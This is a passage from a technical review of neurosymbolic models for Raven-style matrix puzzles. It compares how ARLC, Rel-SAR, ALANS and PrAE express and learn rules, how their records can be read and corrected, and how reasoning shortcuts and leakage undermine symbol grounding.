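Camposampiero and colleagues propose adding a similar check to the formula itself:

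(o₁ + o₂ + o₃ − x₁ − x₂) + (o₁ + o₂ + o₃) − (o₁ + o₄ + x₁).

The first bracket makes the prediction. The remaining terms subtract the sum of the first column from the sum of a row, which gives zero if the rule is distribute three. If the sums differ, the prediction is wrong and the rule's score falls. The longer formula fills eleven slots, so it would not fit in Learn-VRF's template.

The check does not break the tie in their own example. The first column is 9 + 6 + 3 = 18, the same as the sum of each complete row, so the extra terms cancel. Checking the middle column, which adds up to 5, would have broken the tie. The tie might also be harmless here, since RAVEN's ten colours are numbered 0 to 9 and no candidate could match a prediction of 13.

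The idea does work for the rows (1,3,4), (2,2,4) and (1,2,?). Without the check, addition and distribute three again tie, and they predict 3 and 5, both possible colours. The complete rows each add up to 8 but the first column adds up to 4, so the check eliminates distribute three.

Going from six slots to twelve raised ARLC's average accuracy on I-RAVEN from 90.2% to 92.4%, and its accuracy on Center from 95.2% to 98.4%. This suggests the extra slots are useful, but showing that ARLC learned a check like this one would require reading the learned weights.

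### Programmed and learned rules

Because a designer can write rules into ARLC's slots or leave them to training, the same model allows a direct comparison of the two. Both studies gave ARLC the true attributes, so perception plays no part in these Center scores:

| Version of ARLC | Camposampiero and colleagues | Hersche and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules programmed by hand | 97.2% | 99.6% |
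| Rules learned from scratch | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Programmed, then trained | 97.6% | 99.6% |

In the later study, rules learned from scratch were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than hand-written ones, a gap smaller than the learned version's standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten training runs. In the earlier study, the learned rules were more accurate. So on these puzzles, 480 learned parameters do about as well as rules written by people who know how the dataset works.

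ARLC needs no rule labels for this. Training only rewards it for predicting the third panel of each row, including the right answer in the bottom row. It can learn addition because addition is often the best way to make that prediction. But ARLC is given the true attributes, which makes the task much easier. SCL and NVSA scored slightly higher on Center, though both had to work from images.

Training a network on something new often erases what it learned earlier, but Hersche and colleagues emphasise that the programmed rules survived training. This is perhaps less impressive than it sounds, because small adjustments can hardly change the programmed choices. To program a slot, they give the chosen panel a weight of 100,000 and every other option a weight of 0, then scale the weights to add up to 1.

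The programmed version also helps diagnose errors. In the three configurations with grids, the learned rules scored between 80% and 89% on I-RAVEN in the earlier study, well below their scores in the other configurations. The programmed rules scored between 82% and 90%, hardly any better, so poor learning cannot be the main problem. Camposampiero and colleagues trace the errors to three rules for position that the template cannot express, so more training data would not help. Under arithmetic plus, for example, the third panel has an object in every cell that is occupied in either of the first two. The template treats the whole arrangement as a single value, and adding two such values does not combine their cells.

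### Rules as exponents

Rel-SAR, whose frontend appeared earlier, addresses this with two general formulas, one for numerical rules and one for logical rules. In the numerical formula, each panel's vector has an exponent, which multiplies its value. For a row of three panels with values v₁, v₂ and v₃, this gives

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ = r.

A rule consists of the exponents p₁, p₂ and p₃ and the result r. Addition has the exponents −1, −1 and 1 and the result 0, because v₃ − v₁ − v₂ = 0. Distribute three has the exponents 1, 1 and 1 and any result that is the same for every row. Constant and progression need only two neighbouring panels, with exponents −1 and 1, and r is the size of the step.

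A neural network takes the context panels as input and outputs exponents that should give the same result in every row. Rel-SAR then calculates r from the rows and solves the equation for the missing panel. This method could handle the unlisted rule in (1,2,2), (1,3,3) and (2,1,?). If the network output the exponents for addition, both complete rows would give −1, and solving the equation for the bottom row would give 2. But Camposampiero and colleagues' matrix remains ambiguous in this formula, because both complete rows give 0 with the exponents for addition and 18 with those for distribute three.

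The logical formula works cell by cell and can reverse "full" and "empty" in any panel before applying AND. It expresses the position version of arithmetic plus by requiring a cell in the third panel to be empty exactly when that cell is empty in both of the others. With the true attributes, Rel-SAR scored between 97.7% and 98.8% in the three configurations with grids, well above ARLC.

The improvement came at least as much from people extending the range of rules the model could express as from better learning. Sun and colleagues also describe a longer logical formula that covers XOR, one of PGM's relations. They used the shorter one, which cannot express XOR, because RAVEN needs only two logical rules.

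How much Rel-SAR learns about rules depends on which labels it is trained with. When it learns from images without attribute labels, rule labels supply the correct exponents and results, so it only has to find the attributes. Sun and colleagues explain that without rule labels, the model struggles to learn meaningful panel descriptions from images. When it is given attribute labels, it only has to find the rules, which it does by looking for exponents that give matching results.

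### How much of this is induction

All three of these backends receive the attributes and their possible values in advance, and all three assume that rules apply along rows. They differ in the rest of what they receive and in what they work out for themselves:

| | ALANS | ARLC | Rel-SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General form of a rule | an operator with one, two or three inputs | twelve slots for adding and subtracting panels | exponents and a result, or a logical formula |
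| Learned in training | matrices for the values | five rules | a network that proposes exponents |
| Worked out for each puzzle | the operator | the weight of each rule | the exponents and the result |
| Labels besides the answer | the type of relation | true attributes | true rules or true attributes |

In the thesis quoted earlier, Zhang writes that ALANS "fully implements the induction process as on-the-fly optimization". Of the three, ALANS best fits the word "induction", because it constructs an operator from each puzzle and can arrive at one that nobody specified in advance. But "fully" seems too strong, because the designers decided that a rule is a single matrix between panels, and the labels narrow the search during training.

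ARLC induces its five rules during training. When it solves a puzzle, the rules are fixed and it only works out which of them fit, as PrAE does with its list. Its template can express "add the counts and subtract one" as x₁ + x₂ + o₃ − o₁ − o₂, but ARLC could use this formula only if it had already learned it from other puzzles. Still, it learns the standard rules without labels that name them or identify the puzzles they apply to, which neither PrAE nor NVSA can do.

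Rel-SAR is harder to classify. It determines the exponents separately for each puzzle, so new combinations are possible in principle, but the network that produces them was trained on familiar rules. When its training includes the correct exponents, Rel-SAR is closer to recognising rules than to discovering them.

None of the three can discover a rule that links two attributes. Suppose the third panel's size is the sum of the first two sizes when its shape is a triangle, and their difference when it is a square. A person might well notice this, but a backend that looks for a separate rule for each attribute cannot express it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ALANS could fail when attributes depend on each other. They also point out that it needs a fixed, known range of values for each attribute, whereas in the real world that range may change.

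## What can be read and corrected inside a split model

Whether a designer wrote its rules or it learned them, a split model computes a series of named quantities on its way to an answer. Anyone who saves these numbers has a record of how the model solved the puzzle. For PrAE, the record of one puzzle contains:

- the probabilities of the possible positions, numbers, types, sizes and colours in each of the sixteen panels
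- the probability of each rule for each attribute
- the predicted attributes of the missing panel, again as probabilities
- the distance between this prediction and each of the eight candidates

### Correcting one value

The first section imagined a person correcting a miscount in the eighth panel of the running example, whose rows are (1,2,3), (1,3,4) and (1,2,?). To put numbers on this, suppose that PrAE's frontend gives that panel a 90% chance of having three figures and a 10% chance of having two, and reads the other panels as in the earlier calculation. If the person sets the count to two and runs the backend again, the entries for number change as follows:

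| Entry | With the misreading | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the eighth panel | 3 (0.9) or 2 (0.1) | 2 (1.0) |
| Rule | addition 98%, progression by one 2% | addition 90%, progression by one 10% |
| Predicted count | 4 (0.90) or 3 (0.10) | 3 (0.90) or 4 (0.10) |
| Distance to a three-figure candidate | 0.369 | 0.000 |
| Distance to a four-figure candidate | 0.000 | 0.368 |

Correcting the second panel's count from three to two changes the prediction from four figures to three, as it should under addition. The rule probabilities are less helpful for finding the mistake, because addition scores higher with the misreading than without it. The misread row (1,3,?) rules out progression by one, which the true row (1,2,?) allows. A confident choice of rule therefore doesn't show that the frontend read the panels correctly.

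In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) consider such models interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meaning to the symbols. The example meets the first condition, since a person could check the sums by hand. On a 3×3 grid, however, the score of a single position rule can sum over hundreds of millions of cases, so a person can read the score but could hardly check the calculation. The second condition can fail without any sign in the record, as the next section explains.

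Marra and colleagues also point out that these explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not explain how the neural network arrived at its symbols. For example, PrAE's record does not show why the frontend detected three figures instead of two.

### What a monolithic network offers instead

Researchers can also look for explanations inside a monolithic network. A saliency map, or heatmap, marks the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. A probe is a simple classifier trained to extract a property, such as size, from the network's internal vectors. A designer can also give the network an extra output that names the rule, as Barrett and colleagues did with WReN. The table compares these methods with a split model's record, using the three senses of "interpretable" from the first section.

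| Explanation | Readable | Faithful | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split model's record | yes | for the backend only | yes |
| Heatmap | shows where, not what | roughly, at best | no |
| Probe | yes, for properties with labels | unknown without further tests | only if editing the vector changes the answer |
| Extra output | yes | no | no |

Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, uses gradients to find the image regions that influence a network's prediction, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Its heatmaps are hard to interpret on matrix puzzles because several attributes occupy the same pixels. A map that highlighted two triangles in the eighth panel wouldn't show whether the network had used their number, type, size or colour. *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) adds that heatmaps can look extremely similar even when a network's predictions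 are very different.

Probing a monolithic network is a stronger alternative to splitting the model. In *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020) looked for attributes inside SCL, their monolithic network, and found a single unit that tracked an object's size. Its output was about 5 for the first size and fell by roughly 2.5 with each successive size. A linear readout of SCL's vectors recovered the objects' attributes with 99.4% accuracy in Center, 85.8% in 2x2Grid and 79.8% in 3x3Grid.

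PrAE's frontend does no better on 2x2Grid, where its accuracy for type, size and colour on I-RAVEN averages 85.6%. The comparison is loose because Wu and colleagues used attribute labels to fit their readout and trained SCL on seven times as many puzzles. Still, the result weakens the transparency claim. It would weaken it further if editing the attributes inside SCL changed its answers in the right way. So far, the evidence that SCL uses these attributes is indirect. During training on Left-Right puzzles, SCL's accuracy rose as the readout's error fell.

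A probe can be accurate without detecting the property it was meant to detect. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that linear probes can achieve high accuracy even on random control tasks, because a network's vectors have so many dimensions. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a probe of a language model that identified with 100% accuracy whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. But each type of question came from a different dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise the datasets instead. The same problem could arise with a Raven network. Rules for position occur only in configurations with grids, so a probe could appear to detect such rules when it was only detecting a grid.

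Sahoo and colleagues also edited the vectors to shift the model's internal state from one reasoning type towards another. They compared the effect with shifts of equal size in twenty random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well, so the experiment gave no good evidence that the model used the information the probe had found. In a split model, the backend relies on the attribute values by design, because it receives no other input.

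When WReN's extra output describes a puzzle wrongly, that is a useful sign that its answer may also be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found that the network answered 87.4% of puzzles correctly when it described their relations, objects and attributes correctly, but only 34.8% when it did not. The relations mattered most, with 86.8% correct answers when WReN named them correctly and 32.1% otherwise. This doesn't show that the description produced the answer, because a puzzle that is hard to see could cause errors in both. Since the network's overall score was 76.9%, the figures also imply that it answered about 7% of all puzzles correctly while describing them wrongly.

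### Locating an error

With RAVEN's records of panel contents and rules, researchers can check each stage of a split model separately. Zhang and colleagues did this with PrAE after training it only on 2x2Grid. It answered 78.6% of the 2x2Grid puzzles in RAVEN correctly, but only 28.6% of the 3x3Grid puzzles. Their results for size show where some of this loss occurs:

| Configuration | Objects per panel | Sizes read correctly | Size rule identified |
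|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 1 | 68.45% | 98.95% |
| 2x2Grid | up to 4 | 71.26% | 90.45% |
| 3x3Grid | up to 9 | 71.42% | 65.30% |

The frontend reads sizes about as accurately on one grid as on the other, so the fault must arise between reading objects and finding rules, where uncertainty about individual objects accumulates. The result for Center fits this explanation. The frontend reads sizes slightly less accurately there, but with only one object per panel, the backend almost always finds the rule.

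Number and position provide a further check. PrAE also combines information from nine cells for these attributes, but its frontend is 99.7% accurate at detecting whether a cell contains an object, so little uncertainty can accumulate. The backend identified the rule for number or position in 92.8% of the 3x3Grid puzzles, slightly more often than on 2x2Grid.

Only size isolates the problem this clearly. Between 2x2Grid and 3x3Grid, the frontend's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 83.49% for type and from 85.15% to 62.69% for colour, so worse reading probably accounts for some of the missed rules for those attributes. Even for size, accuracy measures only whether the most probable value is correct. The frontend may have assigned lower probabilities to its correct readings on 3x3Grid, a layout absent from its training, and the accuracy figures cannot distinguish this from accumulation over more objects.

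In Out-InCenter, where one object sits inside another, the same check reveals a different fault. Each puzzle has six rules, covering the type, size and colour of each object. The backend always identified the type rules, and it identified the size and colour rules about 93% of the time. Even if no two of its mistakes fell in the same puzzle, they could affect at most 28% of the puzzles. But PrAE got 52% wrong, so in at least 24% of the puzzles it found every rule and still chose the wrong panel.

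In those puzzles, the backend must have applied the right rules to bad values. The frontend read only 53.5% of the sizes correctly, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the overlap changing how the objects look. Someone trying to improve PrAE would therefore work on the frontend for Out-InCenter and on how the model summarises panels for 3x3Grid, a difference that the final scores alone would not show.

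### Replacing the frontend

With a split model, one can also remove a suspect part and see how much improves. Zhang and colleagues did this with ALANS, which constructs its rules from each puzzle. They gave its backend the true attributes (oracle perception) on their three tests with rules held out of training. The averages were:

| Candidates | Attributes from images | True attributes | Share of errors removed |
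|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN-style | 79.63% | 93.12% | 66% |
| I-RAVEN-style | 65.42% | 87.45% | 64% |

Given perfect information about the panels, the ALANS backend makes about two thirds fewer errors with both kinds of candidates. The remaining errors come from reasoning, so better image recognition alone could not bring ALANS to 100% on these tests.

The share attributed to perception is harder to interpret because supplying true attributes removes uncertainty as well as errors, and uncertainty hurts the performance of ALANS's backend even when the most probable values are right. On the RAVEN-style puzzles, its frontend read 98.5% of types and 97.1% of sizes correctly, but only 76.3% of colours, so the improvement probably comes from both corrected colours and greater certainty. ALANS also learns its number matrices together with its frontend. If the version with true attributes learned its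 own matrices, some of the gain could come from those matrices being better.

### Right answers with wrong rules

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often ALANS recorded the correct type of relation, meaning one with one, two or three inputs. For colour, it was right in only 42.85% of the puzzles with RAVEN-style candidates and 28.38% of those with I-RAVEN-style candidates. Picking one of the three types at random would be right a third of the time. Yet ALANS answered 79.63% and 65.42% of the same puzzles correctly. So with each kind of candidates, it must have answered at least about 37% of the puzzles correctly while recording the wrong type of colour relation.

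That is far more than WReN's 7%, although ALANS was given a harder test with unfamiliar rules. Poor colour recognition is only part of the reason. In the localism test, where ALANS is trained on arithmetic and then tested on progressions, it identified the relation for type in 44.25% of the RAVEN-style puzzles, despite recognising types almost perfectly.

A model can get the right answer with the wrong rule in several ways. Two rules may agree on the last row, as addition and progression do for (1,2,?), where both give 3. The candidates may also all share the same value for an attribute. In the earlier I-RAVEN example, all eight had size 2, so a mistake about size would have added the same distance to each and left the choice unchanged.

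ALANS can also choose an answer that differs from the prediction of its most probable relation, because it adds up the predictions from all three types of relation, weighted by how well each fits. Suppose that for colour it gives 40% to a relation with three inputs, which predicts colour 8, and 35% and 25% to the other two types, which both predict colour 5. Colour 5 wins with 60%, although the most probable relation in the record predicts colour 8. PrAE avoids this in testing because it applies only the most probable rule.

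ARLC mixes its rules too. Camposampiero and colleagues give each rule a weight proportional to e^score, where the score is the number of complete rows that the rule predicts correctly. With the four hand-programmed rules, the running example gives:

| Rule | Rows predicted correctly | Weight | Prediction for (1,2,?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic plus | 2 | 61% | 3 |
| Progression | 1 | 22% | 3 |
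| Distribute three | 0 | 8% | 3 |
| Arithmetic minus | 0 | 8% | −1 |

Addition is the only rule that fits both complete rows, but it contributes only 61% of the prediction. Another 31% also supports an answer of three figures but comes from rules that the complete rows contradict. The explanation "the answer is 3 because 1 + 2 = 3" is easy to read, but it leaves out over a third of the calculation. The full table includes all of it but is no longer a simple explanation. With more rules or less clear-cut scores, the difference between the simple explanation and the full calculation would grow.

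A model can avoid mixtures by committing to one rule. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), which is not about matrices, a neural network selects a rule from a learned rulebook and the model then applies that rule alone. People can read the whole rulebook in advance, and they can edit it or add their own rules. Because a neural network makes the selection, a user can find out which rule produced an answer but not why the network selected it.

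ALANS's record is faithful to the model's reasoning even when it contains a wrong rule, because the model gave that rule the most weight. This makes the record useful for judging whether to trust the model on other puzzles, but a wrong rule counts against the idea that a split model's correct answers come with correct explanations.

### Whether people can use the record

No published study appears to have given people the record of a Raven-style split model and asked them to predict or repair its answers. The models' developers did the analyses above, and they had the true attributes and rules for comparison, which an ordinary user would not have.

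The closest evidence on reading symbolic explanations comes from *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026). In this study, 99 people saw examples of plants and mushrooms with explanations generated from handwritten rules, then classified new examples without explanations. People who had read explanations that grouped related details, such as "water or mud", classified more accurately than those who had read the full explanations. Those whose explanations also left out irrelevant details answered faster. The overall effect on accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and every group received explanations, so the study does not show that symbolic explanations are better than none. The results do suggest that a complete record, with probabilities for five attributes in sixteen panels, is a poor explanation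 to give people.

*Beyond Attribution* (2024) tested prediction more directly. People received an explanation of an image classifier's decision and had to predict how the classifier would respond to altered versions of the image. They did better when the explanation stated which concepts were sufficient for the decision, or which changes would reverse it, than when it scored how much each concept mattered. A rule such as addition is closer to the first two kinds of explanation than to the scores, because it determines what the answer would be with other values.

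Concept bottleneck models are the closest to split models in how users can correct them. They first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then compute the answer from them, so users can correct a concept and get a new answer. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that participants would change a concept were about five times as high when the model had got concepts wrong. So people can notice such errors, but they leave many uncorrected. The study's statistical analysis implies that even among participants who used the option to change concepts, a typical person did so in only about 35% of the trials with wrong concepts. Participants in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) understood the model better after changing concepts, but they had to try one change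 after another and gave the model's predictions little weight.

The benefit is clearer when a program makes the corrections. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), automatic corrections raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 81.74% to 87.06%. They fixed 41% of the wrong answers but also changed 2.67% of the right ones. A correction could also make a right answer wrong in a split model, even if its rules are correct. If the frontend reads the last row of the running example as (2,1,?) instead of (1,2,?), the two errors cancel and addition still gives three. Correcting only the first panel changes the row to (1,1,?) and the prediction to two.

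## Whether the frontend's symbols mean what their labels say

Correcting a value in a split model's record helps only if the value means what its label indicates. PrAE is trained without size labels, so its frontend could use "3" for a different size than its designer intended and still produce correct answers.

### Right sums from misread digits

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain the problem with handwritten digits. A network reads two images, a program adds the two numbers, and training rewards only a correct sum. Suppose there are just two kinds of training example: a 4 and a 5, which add up to 9, and a 3 and a 2, which add up to 5. The network can fit both by reading every digit correctly, but it can also fit them another way:

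| Image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Alternative reading | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The alternative gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut: the model gives accurate answers that obey its rules but grounds its symbols incorrectly. Training on more images of the same two pairs would not fix the problem, and measuring accuracy on new images of those pairs would not reveal it.

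The problem appears when someone reuses the symbols. In another of their examples, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A car whose network confuses the two still stops whenever it should. But if designers put the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will take pedestrians in the road for a red light and drive on.

To state the condition formally, let g be the true values in an input, α(g) the values that the network reads, and β the program that computes the answer. A reading α is a shortcut if it differs from the correct reading and

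β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is therefore

Σ 1[ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1,

where the sum runs over all the readings that the network can learn. Each reading counts as 1 if it meets the condition and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct reading. Four factors determine the result:

- The knowledge in the program. Take two features, C₁ and C₂, that are each 0 or 1. If the answer is 2C₁ + C₂, every combination has its own answer, so there are no shortcuts. If the answer is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations share an answer and the network can confuse them freely.
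- The training data. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 to the digit examples forces the network to read the 5 correctly, and therefore also the 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then settles the 3 and the 2.
- The class of networks. Suppose the answer says whether two bits differ. A network that reads both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts. If it has to read each bit separately and in the same way, only one remains, which swaps 0 and 1.
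- The loss. Training can demand more than correct answers. For example, it can require that another network be able to redraw the image from the values, which excludes readings that merge two digits.

If the count is zero and the backend adds up probabilities in the standard way, a network that fits the answers perfectly, given unlimited data, must read the values correctly.

### Which relabellings Raven's rules allow

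No published work appears to have applied this condition to the rules of matrix puzzles, so the derivation below uses only the definitions of those rules.

Suppose the frontend reads the value v of some attribute as f(v) in every panel, whatever the object's other attributes. This relabelling preserves a rule if every row that obeys the rule still obeys it afterwards. The frontend relabels the candidates too, so if f preserves the rule and gives different values different labels, the backend still chooses the right panel.

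- Constant rows (v,v,v) become (f(v), f(v), f(v)), so any f will do.
- Distribute three survives any one-to-one f. If two values shared a label, a row that contained both would no longer have three different values.
- Progression requires equal steps. Since (1,2,3) and (2,3,4) must both remain evenly spaced, all the steps between neighbouring values must be the same, which means that f(v) = kv + c. A step of k = 0 would turn the progression into a constant row, and larger steps than 1 would not fit in the attribute's range. This leaves f(v) = ±v + c.
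- Arithmetic requires f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). It follows that f(2) = 2f(1), f(3) = 3f(1) and so on, so f(v) = cv.

The limited range removes most of the remaining freedom. If there are six sizes numbered 1 to 6, the shift f(v) = v + 1 would need a seventh. Progression therefore leaves only the correct reading and a complete reversal, f(v) = 7 − v, which turns the rising row (1,2,3) into the falling row (6,5,4). Arithmetic leaves only the correct reading, because doubling would need sizes up to 12. For the six sizes, the number of possible readings falls as training includes more rules:

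| Rules for size in training | Readings that survive | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Constant only | any | 46,656 |
| Constant and distribute three | any one-to-one reading | 720 |
| Constant, distribute three and progression | correct or reversed | 2 |
| All four | correct | 1 |

Even with constant rules alone, correct answers usually depend on telling sizes apart, which leaves the 720 one-to-one readings.

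The number given to the smallest size matters too. If sizes run from 0 to 5, the frontend can also satisfy the addition rule by labelling every size 0, since 0 + 0 = 0, although it could then no longer tell the candidates apart by size. A mismatch between the dataset and the backend would be worse. Suppose the dataset's arithmetic counts the smallest size as 1, but the backend counts it as 0. The dataset's row (1,2,3) then becomes (0,1,2), which breaks the addition rule even though the frontend has read every size correctly. Training would therefore push the frontend to label each size one step too large, except the largest, which has no higher label.

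Rule labels can prevent some mismatches between the frontend's symbols and their names. The label "rises by one" excludes a reversed order of values, which "progression" would allow. Labels for constant and distribute three cannot exclude any one-to-one relabelling, because both rules still hold after it. They do discourage merging, since a row with three different sizes would look constant if the frontend gave them all the same symbol. Rule labels also discourage the frontend from reporting colour under the name "size", because the two attributes often follow different rules.

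A training set with only constant and distribute three, like the smaller of Li's two reduced sets, therefore cannot determine which size is which. Adding progressions determines the order of the sizes, provided that some progressions have steps of one. If all of them had steps of two, odd and even sizes would never occur in the same progression, and the frontend could swap 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6. The direction of the order remains undetermined unless the labels specify it. Adding arithmetic as well fixes the meaning completely, provided that the backend's rules are fixed and its numbering is right.

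### Shortcuts as symmetries

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study such relabellings as symmetries of the constraints, meaning rearrangements of the labels that turn every valid reading into a valid reading. Swapping odd and even sizes is one example. This swap is possible because the constraints fall into separate groups that need not be relabelled in the same way.

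Connected constraints can have symmetries too. In one of their examples, three images have the labels 0, 1 and 2. Each label must be one more than the label before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a constraint, but the rotations (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) satisfy every constraint, so a test that tries only swaps would miss both shortcuts. Fixing one label removes both. RAVEN's progressions do not wrap around, so the ends of the range rule out such rotations without a fixed label.

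A program can easily check all 720 one-to-one relabellings of six sizes. But Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a problem has no shortcuts is coNP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard.

Their program took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. Requiring a one-to-one reading removed every shortcut in two of the digit tasks, but the two driving tasks still had at least 10,000 each. A simple repair procedure needed 21 values fixed by hand for one driving task and failed on the other. Takemura and colleagues built the constraints for the driving tasks from a handful of artificial examples, so the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts.

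### What PrAE's size readings show

PrAE's results for size in the Center configuration, mentioned in the previous section, look like a possible case of relabelling, because the backend found almost every rule although the frontend misread nearly a third of the sizes. The other attributes followed the same pattern:

| Attribute in Center | Values read correctly | Rule identified |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 89.89% | 100.00% |
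| Size | 68.45% | 98.95% |
| Colour | 75.15% | 97.60% |

If the errors in size were independent, the frontend would read the size correctly in all eight context panels in only about 5% of the puzzles. Consistent relabelling could explain how the backend still found the rule, since a rule can hold even when every label is wrong. Uncertainty in the frontend's output could also explain it. If the frontend gives the true size a probability of 40% and a neighbouring size 45%, the reading counts as an error, but the backend can still use the 40%.

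The derivation above makes a simple relabelling unlikely. Swapping two of the six sizes would give an accuracy of 67% if all six were equally common, which is close to the observed figure. But the swap would also disrupt many progressions and sums, so the backend should have missed far more than 1% of the size rules, unless nearly all of them were constant or distribute three. Reversing the order of all six sizes would preserve the progressions but make every size wrong.

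PrAE's final answers are also evidence against relabelling. It chose the right panel in 76.5% of the Center puzzles in RAVEN. The backend missed a rule in at most 3.45% of the puzzles, so in at least 20% it found every rule and still chose the wrong panel. Blurred or merged values could cause these errors by making similar candidates hard to tell apart, but a consistent one-to-one relabelling would not, because it applies to the candidates as well. PrAE's higher score on I-RAVEN, 90.45%, fits this explanation, since most wrong candidates there differ from the right answer in more than one attribute.

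Settling this would require a confusion matrix, which shows how often the frontend assigns each label to each true size. If most errors for a given size went to the same wrong label, that label would have a different meaning from the intended one, whereas errors spread over neighbouring sizes would indicate that the frontend just measures size badly. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report are not enough to distinguish these cases. The guarantee for perfectly trained networks doesn't apply either, because PrAE solved only 78.6% of the puzzles even in the configuration it was trained on.

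### When the rules are learned too

If the backend learns its rules, a wrong reading and a wrong rule can cancel out and still produce the right answer. Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut and note that these can vastly outnumber ordinary shortcuts.

If the backend uses fixed rules for Raven's tasks, arithmetic excludes the reversed reading, because (1,2,3) becomes (6,5,4) and 6 + 5 is not 4. But a backend that can learn the rule "add the first two values and subtract 7" gets the right result for every reversed row (here, 6 + 5 − 7 = 4), so arithmetic no longer determines which end of the scale is which.

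Rel-SAR's formula for numerical rules allows this reversal, because it only requires the third value minus the first two to be the same in every row. That difference is 0 with the correct reading and −7 with the reversed one. Training Rel-SAR with rule labels excludes the reversal, because the labels specify the 0. ALANS's labels specify only the type of relation, which would not exclude it. Even so, ALANS's frontend read 97.1% of sizes correctly in the tests described earlier, so a model does not necessarily learn an available shortcut.

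ARLC avoids this problem because it receives the true attributes, but correct symbols do not guarantee correct rules. In one of Marconato and colleagues' examples, a model must learn to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, but its training pairs never include an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can read every digit correctly and still learn a rule that fails on the missing pairs.

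### When a symbol carries extra information

Even a correctly named output can carry information that its name doesn't mention, which is known as leakage. Suppose a model must say whether a picture contains a triangle or a square, but its only named feature is "triangle". Training might produce these outputs:

| Picture | Output for "triangle" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shape | 0.1 | no |
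| Only a square | 0.4 | yes |
| A triangle | 0.9 | yes |

The output is always right about triangles when rounded to 0 or 1. But a learned answer stage can return "yes" whenever the output is above 0.25, so that 0.4 in effect means "square". A person who sees the 0.4, checks that there is no triangle and changes the value to 0 will make a right answer wrong.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call this intervention harm. Leakage is more likely when the named features do not contain everything needed for the answer, as in this example. Some models therefore have a separate, unnamed channel for the missing information. Earlier research had suggested that leakage is harmless if this channel carries everything the named features lack and information about each named feature stays in that feature. Verghese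 and colleagues prove that correcting a feature can still increase the expected error by any amount, even if the first condition holds almost exactly and the second holds exactly. This happens because the answer stage has learned to interpret the feature and the unnamed channel together, and the correction changes only the feature.

They also found that training a model to answer well after someone has corrected all its features does not reliably prevent harm when a person corrects only a few, which is all one can expect with hundreds of features. They added a penalty for each correction along the way that increases the error. Combined with the earlier training method, this substantially reduced the harm without making the models less accurate.

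PrAE should be less vulnerable for two reasons. Every attribute that a RAVEN rule can govern has a name, so there is no missing attribute for the frontend to encode under another label. The backend has no trainable parameters, so it cannot learn to interpret a value such as 0.4 as "square".

A fixed backend does not rule out leakage, because it uses the exact probabilities when it compares candidates. Suppose all the objects have size 3, but the frontend assigns sizes 3 and 4 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for light objects, and 0.6 and 0.4 for dark ones. If the size is constant and the known panels of the bottom row contain light objects, the backend might predict 0.9 and 0.1 for the missing panel. The divergence for size is then 0 for a light candidate and 0.063 for a dark one, so the size output favours the light candidate even though both have the same size. This difference may arise because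 dark objects are harder to measure, but training would reinforce it whenever it helped the model choose the right colour.

One test for leakage through this channel is to compare objects that have the same true size and check whether the size probabilities depend on colour, which RAVEN's records make easy. This is better than closing the channel by passing only the most probable size to the backend. That would also discard useful information about uncertain readings, so a drop in accuracy would not prove leakage.

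### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train the frontend on the true values. RAVEN comes with these labels, but someone usually has to supply them for photographs. Labels for only some combinations of values may not be enough, because a flexible network can learn those combinations and misread the rest unless it has to process the objects separately. In Marconato and colleagues' comparison of remedies, concept labels prevented all shortcuts in the digit tasks and in two kinds of artificial scene, but not in the BDD-OIA driving task.

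Training on several tasks at once can replace some of the labels, depending on the tasks. In the digit example, a second task could be to decide whether the first digit is larger than the second. Adding this task excludes the alternative reading given above but allows another, in which 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 1, 4, 3 and 6. Marconato and colleagues propose multiplication instead and state that only the correct reading then remains. This is wrong because swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 leaves both the sums and the products unchanged. Using all three tasks would work, since the sum and product determine the two digits and the comparison determines their order. Similarly, in a matrix dataset, the progression rule fixes the order of the sizes and the arithmetic rule fixes the direction.

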